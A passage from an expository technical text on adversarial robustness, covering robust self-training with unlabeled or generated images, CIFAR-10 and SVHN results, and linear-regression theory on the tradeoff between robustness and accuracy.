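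Their main statistical result bounds the true adversarial loss by the training loss plus terms for the sample size and the complexity of the class of classifiers. The bound applies only if the labeled share of the data is at least a threshold called the "minimum supervision ratio". Below this threshold, a classifier that confidently agrees with its own wrong labels could have a low training loss. In the comparison above, averaging over labeled and unlabeled inputs together would favor the constant classifier whenever fewer than 22% of the inputs have labels. Adding unlabeled data could then make the result worse, unless the learner adjusts the weights on labeled and unlabeled inputs.

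Najafi and colleagues note that a pessimistic enough learner always satisfies the condition, because λ = +∞ lowers the threshold to zero. But the learner must then assume the worst label for every unlabeled input. If the loss is the error rate and 92% of the inputs have no label, the bound is at least 92% for any classifier. In practice they used λ = −1, and on MNIST the error rose sharply when they made λ positive. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2019), a reviewer asked whether anyone could measure the minimum supervision ratio, and when the bound improves on one from the labeled data alone. Najafi and colleagues list estimating the ratio as future work.

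They also claim that a finite VC dimension makes the complexity term vanish as the sample grows, however strong the adversary is. This is false in general. If the example with a million inputs had infinitely many instead, the VC dimension would still be 1, but no finite sample could rule out a classifier that is unstable almost everywhere. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) also describes classes of VC dimension 1 that have no uniform convergence guarantee for robust error. The worst alteration of an input can differ between classifiers, so a bound that holds for each shifted distribution separately does not cover all of these alterations at once.

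## Tests on images with the labels removed

The inequalities for general distributions do not determine how many labels a neural network needs on real data. In 2019, three of the groups that had studied the Gaussian model measured this on images. They hid some of the labels in fully labeled datasets, then trained one network on the labeled images alone, one on the labeled and unlabeled images together, and one on all the images with their true labels. If the network trained with unlabeled images does almost as well as the one with all the labels, most of the benefit of extra data comes from the images rather than their labels.

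The experiments measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack misses more harmful perturbations than a strong one, so it gives a higher robust accuracy.

### Robust self-training

The robust self-training of Carmon and colleagues uses networks that output a probability p(y|x) for each class y. It has three steps:

1. Train a first network on the labeled images with the ordinary loss −log p(y|x).
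2. Give each unlabeled image the class that the first network considers most likely.
3. Train a final network on all the images with a robust loss, multiplying the loss on pseudo-labeled images by a weight w.

The robust loss of an image x with label y is

−log p(y|x) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ).

The two terms again stand for accuracy and stability, in a form close to the TRADES loss of Zhang and colleagues. The label appears only in the first term, so an image with a wrong pseudo-label can still make the network more stable. Carmon and colleagues set β to 6. On CIFAR-10, where they had ten times as many unlabeled images as labeled ones, they set w to 0.1 to give the two groups equal total weight.

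The maximum has no formula, so adversarial training approximates it with a projected gradient attack of ten small steps. Each step changes every pixel in the direction that raises the divergence, then pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, each color value on the scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8.

UAT++, the most successful method of Uesato and colleagues, applies the pseudo-label to the worst altered image instead of the unaltered one and adds a similar stability term. The two groups reached similar robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their networks, batch sizes and unlabeled images also differed. Carmon and colleagues conclude that the results do not show which loss is better.

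Carmon and colleagues also trained networks whose robustness they could certify, which means proving that no perturbation of a given size changes the answer. For these networks, they replaced the worst alteration in the loss with random noise of standard deviation 0.25 in every coordinate. At test time, the network classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image, and the most frequent label is the answer. By a theorem of Cohen and colleagues, if a share p of all possible noisy copies gets this label, no change of Euclidean length below 0.25·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share of 96% gives a radius of about 0.44. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/255. (The share is an estimate from 10,000 copies, so each guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.)

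### How much of the gain remains without labels

The table shows robust accuracy in five experiments. The last column shows how much of the gain from extra labeled data remains when the extra images have no labels.

| Experiment | ε | Labeled images only | With unlabeled images | With all labels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, 73,000 labels | 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
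| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN, 1,000 labels | 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 10,000 labels | 8/255 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 40% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 5,000 labels | 8/255 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | 15% |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the papers used different attacks. Carmon and colleagues used up to 100 gradient steps from ten random starting points, Uesato and colleagues used 20 steps, and Zhai and colleagues used 7.

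SVHN comes with a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra set. The extra images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points without their labels and by 11.1 points with them. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.435 rose from 65.0% with the core set alone to 69.7% with the unlabeled extra images and 70.0% with their true labels.

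This experiment does not show what happens when labels are scarce. The first network had 73,000 labels and classified 98.4% of the extra images correctly, so its pseudo-labels were almost the same as the true labels. Uesato and colleagues ran a harder test. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 10,000 training images for validation, kept the labels of 4,000 others and added as many as 32,000 unlabeled images. For SVHN, they kept only 1,000 labels and added as many as 60,000 unlabeled images. Even with so few labels, more than nine tenths of the gain remained.

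Uesato and colleagues report a higher share of the improvement, 97.6% for CIFAR-10 and 97.9% for SVHN. These figures seem to be ratios of the accuracies, since 54.1 divided by 55.5 is about 97.5%. Their results give 94% and 91% when calculated as shares of the improvement.

Labels matter much more for standard accuracy than for robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues repeated the SVHN experiment with standard training in both stages. Accuracy on unaltered images was 96.6% with the core set, 97.1% with pseudo-labels on the extra images and 98.2% with the true labels. Pseudo-labels gave about a third of the gain from true labels, compared with 96% of the gain in robust accuracy. Both comparisons used the same dataset and first network, so this is good evidence that robustness makes unlabeled images unusually valuable.

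### Why one method gained less

Zhai and colleagues' method closed much less of the gap, but their results show where the remaining gap comes from. They report a "defense success rate", the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is this rate multiplied by standard accuracy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Defense success rate | Robust accuracy |
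|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labels | 73.8% | 50.8% | 37.5% |
| 10,000 labels and 40,000 unlabeled images | 73.4% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| 50,000 labels | 85.4% | 58.5% | 50.0% |

The unlabeled images made the network nearly as stable as one trained with all the labels, but did not improve its accuracy on unaltered images. If its standard accuracy had been 85.4%, the same defense success rate would have given a robust accuracy of 49.5%, so almost all of the remaining gap in robust accuracy comes from its lower standard accuracy.

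This fits how the method chooses its labels. It takes them from the current network, which is undergoing adversarial training, and such training usually lowers standard accuracy. Fixed pseudo-labels come from a separate network trained only for accuracy, so they can also correct the final network's mistakes on unaltered images.

Two other experiments favor fixed labels. Uesato and colleagues found that fixed targets did much better than targets from the current network when they had many unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, although there was little difference on SVHN. Carmon and colleagues tried a method that uses no pseudo-labels and only penalizes unstable predictions on unlabeled images. With the same 500,000 extra images and the same type of network, it reached 56.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training and 55.4% for the best earlier network trained without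 extra images. Carmon and colleagues suspect that a robustly trained network never becomes accurate enough to learn well from its own predictions.

Zhai and colleagues also ran the test on MNIST. With 10,000 labels, adding unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 97.6% to 98.0%, while using all 50,000 labels gave 98.8%. These differences are small because all the networks were already above 96%, so the experiment adds little to the evidence from CIFAR-10.

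### When half the pseudo-labels are wrong

A network trained on 4,000 labeled photographs assigns many wrong pseudo-labels, so Uesato and colleagues tested how much these mistakes matter. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and reserved the first half for training the network that assigns pseudo-labels. In the second half, 4,000 images kept their true labels and the other 16,000 received labels with a controlled amount of error.

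The label errors came from two sources. In one version of the experiment, true labels were replaced at random with wrong ones. In the other, the labels came from a pseudo-labeling network, whose error rate fell from 48% to 7% as its training set grew from 500 to 20,000 images. The network's errors are correlated, because a network that confuses cats with dogs will do so on many similar images.

With random errors, robust accuracy hardly changed until about 20% of the labels were wrong. When half were wrong, it had fallen by less than 10 points and was still 8.0 points above the best method without unlabeled images. With correlated errors, robust accuracy barely changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%, and at 48% the advantage was still 6.3 points.

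Mistakes would matter far more than this in the two-class Gaussian model. If 48% of the pseudo-labels are wrong there, γ is only 0.04, and it takes 625 pseudo-labeled inputs to replace one labeled input. With ten classes, pseudo-labels with the same error rate carry much more information. If the errors are spread evenly, 52% of the images from a class have the right label and only about 5% have each of the wrong ones. If the errors concentrate on one similar class, the gap between the right label and the most common wrong one is smaller, which may be why correlated errors did slightly more harm.

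Uesato and colleagues explain the result by separating accuracy from stability. A mislabeled image contributes little to accuracy, but the network still learns to give the same answer for the image and its altered copies. The results for standard training support this explanation, because it has no stability to gain and wrong labels harmed it much more. Under standard training, each additional percentage point of correlated errors lowered standard accuracy by about 0.78 points, since a network that fits the pseudo-labels also reproduces their mistakes.

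### Half a million images from the web

Hiding labels only simulates having unlabeled data. To test whether unlabeled images could improve on the best existing networks, Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of this collection, but most of the other pictures show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

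They therefore trained a network to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else, and selected the 50,000 images per class that it classified most confidently. They also excluded near-copies of the test images. They estimated that 90–95% of the selected images were relevant, although many of those classified as frogs or deer showed something else. The selection still relied partly on human labeling, because the network had been trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels.

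Robust self-training with these images reached 62.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The best published network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, from Zhang and colleagues, reached 55.4% under the same kind of attack. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own network without the extra images, its robust accuracy began to fall towards the end of training while standard accuracy kept improving. They stopped training early and got 54.1% robust accuracy, whereas the network trained with the extra images did not overfit in this way.

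Certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. The certified gain is smaller than the gains measured under attack and holds only for smaller perturbations, but stronger attacks cannot overturn it.

In experiments by Carmon and colleagues, adding new images improved robustness much more than altering existing ones. They tested cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of distortions, both of which improve standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 51.2% with cutout and 47.4% with AutoAugment, compared with 47.5% for the same training with only ordinary crops and mirror images.

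#### Fewer labels, fewer images and irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues then varied the number of labels while keeping the total number of images fixed. When the first network was trained with only 8,000 labels, the final network was more robust than the best one trained on all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, its robust accuracy was about 2 points below that of the fully labeled network. These counts somewhat understate the labels used, since the selection network was trained with all 50,000.

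The number of unlabeled images made a larger difference. About half of the gain remained with 100,000 images instead of 500,000. With 40,000, the network did worse than the one trained without extra images, probably because Carmon and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for the smaller set. They warn that this makes extrapolation risky, but the results suggest diminishing returns.

One test of irrelevant data replaced some of the 500,000 images with random pictures from the same collection. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when half of the images were relevant, and when 80% were relevant, the gain was close to that from a fully relevant set. A set of only irrelevant images neither helped nor harmed adversarial training, but it lowered the certified accuracy of networks trained with noise.

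This is roughly what the Gaussian theory predicts. In that theory, n inputs of which a share α is relevant help as much as α²n fully relevant inputs, so 500,000 half-relevant images help about as much as 125,000 relevant ones. According to the experiment on the number of images, 125,000 relevant images should give slightly more than half of the gain. The comparison is loose because the experiment with irrelevant images used a smaller network and the "relevant" images included some irrelevant ones.

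#### More images can also hurt

Uesato and colleagues selected images from the same collection differently. They took images found by searching for the names of the ten classes and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Under a 20-step attack, robust accuracy was 59.4% with the top 100,000 images, 62.2% with the top 200,000 and 58.0% with the top 500,000. Standard accuracy also fell with 500,000 images, to 78.3%. They attribute both declines to the larger number of unsuitable images. Carmon and colleagues did well with the same number, perhaps because their selection network had an explicit class for irrelevant images.

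Even the better-selected images helped less than images from CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabeled images from the top 200,000, robust accuracy was 48.6%, about 5.5 points lower than with unlabeled CIFAR-10 images but still 16 points higher than with the 4,000 labels alone.

### Standard self-training gives no robustness

Carmon and colleagues used standard training on a dataset that included their 500,000 extra pseudo-labeled images, and the resulting network had a standard accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255. If the Gaussian theorem for self-training carried over literally to images, standard training on enough pseudo-labeled images would produce a robust network.

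In the Gaussian model, an accurate classifier can fail under attack because it estimates μ poorly. More inputs improve the estimate, but this mechanism does not explain the result on CIFAR-10.

The first network had a standard error of 4.0%. Adding 500,000 inputs with 96% correct pseudo-labels to the 50,000 labeled ones lowered the error only to 3.6%, and the network remained completely vulnerable. In the Gaussian model, a 4.0% error corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.75. If a poor estimate of μ had caused the errors, the added data would have raised that ratio to about 5.4, and fewer than one test image in ten million would have been misclassified.

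Bad pseudo-labels cannot explain this. The certified network was trained on the same extra images and pseudo-labels, with the same settings except for added noise, and had a proven robust accuracy of 63.8% at ε = 2/255. Adversarial training with the same pseudo-labels gave a robust accuracy of 62.5% at ε = 8/255.

However, robust training lowered standard accuracy from 96.4% to 89.7% with adversarial training and to 80.7% with noise. In this respect too, CIFAR-10 resembles the earlier example with fragile features more than the original Gaussian model.

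Standard training could in principle become robust with vastly more images, but it showed no sign of doing so when the training set grew elevenfold.

### Stronger attacks

Most of the 2019 figures for robust accuracy were too high. Uesato and colleagues already showed this with a new attack called MultiTargeted, which lowered the robust accuracy of their best network from 63.7% to 56.3% and that of Zhang and colleagues' network from 57.1% to 52.6%.

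The unlabeled images also deserve less credit under the stronger attack. Among networks of the same depth, UAT++ with 200,000 extra images beat the method of Zhang and colleagues by only 0.8 points, down from 5.1. The best network, which reached 56.3%, was about three times as deep, and Uesato and colleagues do not report a network of that depth trained without extra images. That result therefore does not establish how much of the improvement came from the images and how much from the larger network.

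Researchers later adopted a common test called AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some with access to the network's parameters and some without. In a large study described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robust accuracies that earlier publications had reported. The documentation for the RobustBench leaderboard and software library lists 59.5% for the network of Carmon and colleagues, 3 points below the original figure. Since MultiTargeted had already lowered the network of Zhang and colleagues to 52.6%, most of the 7-point gain from unlabeled images probably remains, although these two figures come from different attacks.

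### From collected images to generated ones

The dataset 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn by its creators in 2020 because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory labels. Researchers already had another reason to look for new sources, since Carmon and colleagues had found few relevant images in it beyond the 500,000 they used. Images generated by diffusion models have since largely replaced collected ones. These models learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new images.

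Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe adversarial training with such images as the state of the art. The table shows CIFAR-10 results they compiled, all under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
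| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

WRN stands for "wide residual network", and the numbers after it give the network's depth and width. The networks in the table differ in size and length of training, so the images do not account for the whole increase. Longer training alone seems to explain little of it, because doubling the number of passes over the data added only 0.6 points with 1 million generated images. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to produce internal features similar to those of the diffusion model. With 50 million images and a different type of network, this raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%.

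Huang and colleagues note that diffusion models are often trained to produce images of a requested class. That class can serve as the label, so a separate classifier does not have to guess pseudo-labels, as it did in the 2019 work. The label can still be wrong if the image does not show the requested class. The diffusion model also learned the classes from the labeled training set, which for CIFAR-10 means the original 50,000 labels.

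This progress is hard to explain with the Gaussian theory. The diffusion models in this method learn only from the original training images, so the images they generate are not fresh draws from the data distribution. In the Gaussian model, neither these images nor altered copies could get around the lower bound. Yet robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 55% to about 72% with the same 50,000 photographs, so earlier training methods left much of the information in them unused. A diffusion model may contribute useful assumptions about what images look like, and a large supply of varied images also reduces the overfitting that Carmon and colleagues saw without extra data.

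The recent experiments vary the number and quality of the images rather than whether the images have true labels. They therefore provide little evidence about the value of labels, and the 2019 experiments remain the more direct test.

### How much higher robust accuracy can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported a robust accuracy of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, slightly higher than the 72.0% that Huang and colleagues reported in February 2026. They found that robust accuracy rose with the size of the network and with the amount and quality of generated data, but the trend approached a limit below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) puts this limit at about 90%.

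Some of the measured errors come from how an allowed perturbation is defined. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that their best network had misclassified, and people also failed to recognize many of them. A change of 8/255 in every pixel can evidently alter a small photograph enough that its original label no longer fits. Counting such an image as an error makes the network look worse than it is, and more images or labels would not fix that.

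## Linear regression where robust training harms accuracy

On CIFAR-10, robust training made networks less accurate on unaltered images, and unlabeled images recovered part of the lost accuracy. The example with fragile features has a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness, but the distribution itself causes it, so it would remain with unlimited data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation, that robust training can lower accuracy just because the training set is too small, even if some predictor is both accurate and robust. They prove for a simple kind of linear regression that unlabeled inputs then remove the conflict.

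### More weights than examples

In linear regression the target is a number instead of a class. Here it is y = xᵀθ*, without any noise, and the learner must find the d true weights θ* from fewer than d examples. The errors are now averages of squared differences:

standard error = E[ (xᵀθ − xᵀθ*)² ] = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*)

robust error = E[ max over allowed x′ of (x′ᵀθ − xᵀθ*)² ]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which we can take to have mean zero. Raghunathan and colleagues assume the allowed alterations are consistent, meaning they never change the correct target: x′ᵀθ* = xᵀθ*. The standard and robust errors of the true weights θ* are therefore both zero.

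With fewer examples than weights, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The standard estimator is the shortest of them in Euclidean length. The augmented estimator is the shortest vector that also fits altered copies of the training inputs, each with its correct target. Fitting these copies is a simple version of adversarial training. It can reduce accuracy even though the copies add only true information.

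### An example with three weights

Suppose θ* = (1, 0, 1), so the target is x₁ + x₃. The three coordinates of the input are independent and normal, with variances 1, 10 and 1. The adversary may add the vector (1, 1, −1) to an input or subtract it, which leaves the target unchanged because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The learner has one labeled example, x = (0, 0, 1) with y = 1.

Fitting this example requires the third weight to be 1. The data do not constrain the other two, so the standard estimator sets them to zero and returns (0, 0, 1). Only the first weight is wrong, by 1, and the standard error is 1.

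Now add the altered copy (1, 1, 0), which also has the target 1. To fit it, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the shortest solution is (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now wrong by only ½, but the second, which was correct, is also wrong by ½. The second coordinate varies ten times as much as the first, so this new mistake costs more than the old one did. The standard error rises to

1 × ¼ + 10 × ¼ = 2.75.

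The copy does make the predictor robust. Adding (1, 1, −1) to an input changes the predictor's output by ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so its robust error is also 2.75. An attack can move the standard estimator's output by 1 in either direction, and its robust error is about 3.6.

If the adversary could only add the vector and not subtract it, the standard estimator's robust error would be about 2.4, and the augmented estimator would have higher standard and robust error. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports such cases on real photographs. Stronger adversarial training raised robust error with training sets of 20 or 50 images, but lowered it when there were enough images.

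Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues gives the change for any data. Let v be the part of θ* that the altered copies newly reveal, and w the part that remains unknown. Then

standard error before − standard error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0), so the right-hand side is 2.75 − 4.5 = −1.75. The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The second term can be negative even though v and w are perpendicular, because Σ weights some directions more than others. If all directions have the same variance, this term is zero and correct extra examples cannot hurt. They also cannot hurt if the training inputs and their copies together determine every weight, because w is then zero. (Another safe case is a single copy whose component outside the span of the training inputs is an eigenvector of Σ. The main text states this condition for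 the copy itself, but the appendix proves it for the component.)

### A staircase

The damage can be much larger than in this example. Raghunathan and colleagues construct a problem in which the input t is nearly always a whole number and occasionally slightly larger. The target is t rounded down, so the true function is a staircase. The learner fits cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, and chooses the curve with the least curvature. This is linear regression on the spline coefficients.

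A straight line fits the whole numbers perfectly, so standard training usually finds a line that errs only on the rare inputs in between. Robust training also requires the curve to be flat from each training input to just above it. Beyond the largest training input, the curve with the least curvature stays flat and misses all the higher steps. If the upper half of the staircase is rare in the data and the training set grows in proportion to the number of steps s, the robust curve's standard error exceeds that of the line by a factor of order s².

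Robust training harms accuracy here only when examples are few and the true function is complicated. An earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), simulated a staircase with noisy targets. Robust training did worse than standard training with few examples, but it caught up as the training set grew and eventually did better. When the steps had height zero, making the true function a flat line, robust training had the lower error at every sample size tested.

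### Robust self-training with the input covariance

In the three-weight example, standard training gives a reasonably accurate predictor, but its weights must change to fit the altered copies. The augmented estimator makes the smallest change to the weights that fits them. It would be better to make the change that least affects predictions on typical inputs, and unlabeled inputs provide the information needed to find it.

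The robust self-training estimator of Raghunathan and colleagues first fits the labeled examples to get θ_std, then uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabeled inputs. The final weights θ_rst minimize

E[ (xᵀθ − xᵀθ_std)² ] = (θ − θ_std)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_std)

under two conditions: they must fit every labeled example exactly, and no allowed alteration of any input, labeled or unlabeled, may change the prediction. There can be infinitely many alterations, but at most d linear equations express them all. The algorithm in the appendix finds these equations by searching repeatedly for an alteration that changes the current predictor's output and adding it as a constraint.

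Theorem 2 states that

standard error of θ_rst ≤ standard error of θ_std,

robust error of θ_rst = standard error of θ_rst.

The first predictor does not have to be the shortest one. The theorem holds for any weights that fit the labeled data.

A short geometric argument proves the first part. The weight vectors that satisfy both conditions form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and θ* belongs to it because the labels have no noise and the alterations are consistent. If Σ defines distance, θ_rst is the point of this set closest to θ_std. By Pythagoras' theorem,

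standard error of θ_rst = standard error of θ_std − E[ (xᵀθ_rst − xᵀθ_std)² ].

The final predictor therefore improves on the first by exactly the average squared difference between their predictions. (The printed proof uses the same geometry but confuses two subspaces. This does not affect the result.) The second part of the theorem follows from the condition that alterations never change the prediction.

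In the three-weight example, the first two weights must again sum to 1. Because the second coordinate has ten times the variance, the estimator puts most of the change on the first weight and returns (10/11, 1/11, 1). The next table shows its errors for the true weights above and for another possibility, θ* = (0, 1, 1), which would produce the same training data.

| Estimator | Weights | Standard error if θ* = (1, 0, 1) | Standard error if θ* = (0, 1, 1) |
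|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Augmented | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 9.09 |

Robust self-training beats standard training in both cases, as the theorem guarantees. But in the second case it is much worse than the augmented estimator. This is also true under attack, because each of these two estimators has the same robust error as standard error. The theorem does not compare robust self-training with ordinary robust training. Robust self-training stays close to the first predictor, which can be a mistake if that predictor is poor.

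In the Gaussian model, the learner can find the line through the class means from the distribution of the unlabeled inputs, but here it can learn only Σ from them, which contains no information about θ*. The improvement from 1 to 0.09 comes from knowing which alterations leave the target unchanged. Without an adversary, the second stage would reproduce the first predictor's outputs exactly, no matter how many unlabeled inputs the learner had.

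The theorem assumes unlimited unlabeled data, so the learner knows Σ exactly and can enforce stability on every possible input. It does not specify how many inputs would be enough. In the three-weight example, a rough estimate of Σ is sufficient. If the learner knows the coordinates are independent, robust self-training beats the standard estimator for θ* = (1, 0, 1) as long as the estimated variance of x₂ is at least 2.4 times that of x₁. The true ratio is 10, so twenty unlabeled inputs would almost always be enough. In high dimension the requirement could be much larger, since fewer than d inputs leave some directions of Σ unobserved.

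*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) extends the idea to features that a model should not rely on, such as words for a group of people when detecting toxic comments. In one example, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the unwanted feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z = (1, 0). A model without s gives z₂ no weight and predicts 2z₁. The shortest solution with s puts a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, so it predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is close to 2, removing s makes the model less accurate, even though s adds no information about the target. With enough unlabeled inputs, a model without s can learn 2z₁ + αz₂ from the other model's pseudo-labels. On celebrity images, toxic comments and an artificial dataset, Khani and Liang found that this kept average accuracy similar to that of the model with s, and changes to s no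 longer affected the predictions.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with the 500,000 additional images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. The table shows results for perturbations of ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
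| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both kinds of accuracy for both robust methods, but did not remove the conflict. Even with them, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network without them, whereas the theorem guarantees that robust self-training is at least as accurate. A fairer measure of the cost of robustness compares networks trained on the same images. For adversarial training, the cost in standard accuracy was 7.9 points without the extra images and 4.6 points with them. For TRADES it fell from 11.2 to 6.7 points. The theorem's other claim, that robust and standard error are equal, is far from true here, since a gap of at least 26 points remained.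 (The robust accuracies come from a gradient attack, so they are probably somewhat too high.)

Smaller perturbations agree better with the theory. On a smaller network, standard training gave a standard accuracy of 94.6%.

| ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Adversarial training | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| 1/255 | Robust self-training | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 92.7% | 77.9% |
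| 2/255 | Robust self-training | 95.2% | 83.5% |

At both network sizes, robust self-training was more accurate on unaltered images than standard training. Some of this gain may come from having more images, but Raghunathan and colleagues do not report standard self-training for the smaller network, so this cannot be checked there. On the larger network, standard self-training raised standard accuracy by 1.2 points, an effect that the linear theory does not predict.

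They also varied the number of labels. Adversarial training reduced standard accuracy most when labels were scarce. Robust self-training also helped more in that case, with a gain in percentage points about three times as large as with a large training set. For small perturbations, robust self-training was more accurate than standard training at every number of labels they tried. These counts again exclude the labels used to select the extra images.

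Robust training does not always reduce standard accuracy. When the adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, training on the worst of ten random changes raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and gave a robust accuracy of 73.9%. Robust self-training also helped in this case, raising standard accuracy further to 95.8% and robust accuracy to 75.1%.

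### Noise and larger perturbations

The geometric argument relies on linear predictors and squared error, and on θ* satisfying both conditions. With label noise, θ* no longer fits the labeled examples. Suppose the label in the three-weight example is 1 + u instead of 1. The standard estimator then has an error of 1 + u², while robust self-training has an error of (1 + 10u²)/11 + u². Robust self-training has the larger error when |u| > 1. For u = 2, the errors are 5 and about 7.7. The stability condition spreads the mistake in the third weight to the other two.

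Theorem 2 does not cover learners that avoid fitting noisy labels exactly. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that, in high dimension with enough label noise, the shortest vector that fits the training data can have near-optimal standard error while its robust error grows without bound. Exact fitting can be harmful even without noise, according to *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021). There, some regularization lowered the robust error of linear classifiers even when the training perturbations never crossed the true boundary between the classes.

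The assumption of consistent alterations is restrictive for linear predictors. If an adversary can shift each coordinate separately, as with ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, it can change the output of any linear predictor with a nonzero weight, so the only consistent θ* is zero. The theorem therefore needs either an adversary who can move inputs only in certain directions or nonlinear features, such as the splines in the staircase problem.

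With a less restricted adversary, whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, θ* has length 1, and the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. For ε below about 0.8, a direct calculation shows that θ* still has the lowest robust error of all linear predictors. For larger ε, the most robust predictor is a shortened copy of θ*. At ε = 1, it is half as long as θ* and has a standard error of 0.25, compared with 0 for θ*, even with unlimited data. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) describes such transitions for more general perturbations.

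### A conflict that more data cannot remove

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some distributions no classifier is both very accurate and robust. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. The other d features are each very weakly correlated with y, and are normal with mean ηy and variance 1.

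For example, let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The average of the weak features has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 and predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. An adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. This shift is too small to change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

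No classifier can combine the two advantages. When the adversary shifts the weak features of a positive-class input whose first feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an unaltered negative-class input whose first feature is wrong. A classifier must mislabel one of the two. The first case is 19 times as common as the second, so each percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

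This bound applies even to a learner who knows the distribution exactly, so unlabeled data cannot raise it. Robust self-training could still use unlabeled inputs to learn that the first feature is the robust one, but the resulting classifier would label only 95% of unaltered inputs correctly. Unlike in the regression example, the alterations here are not consistent, because they change which label is more likely for the input the classifier sees.

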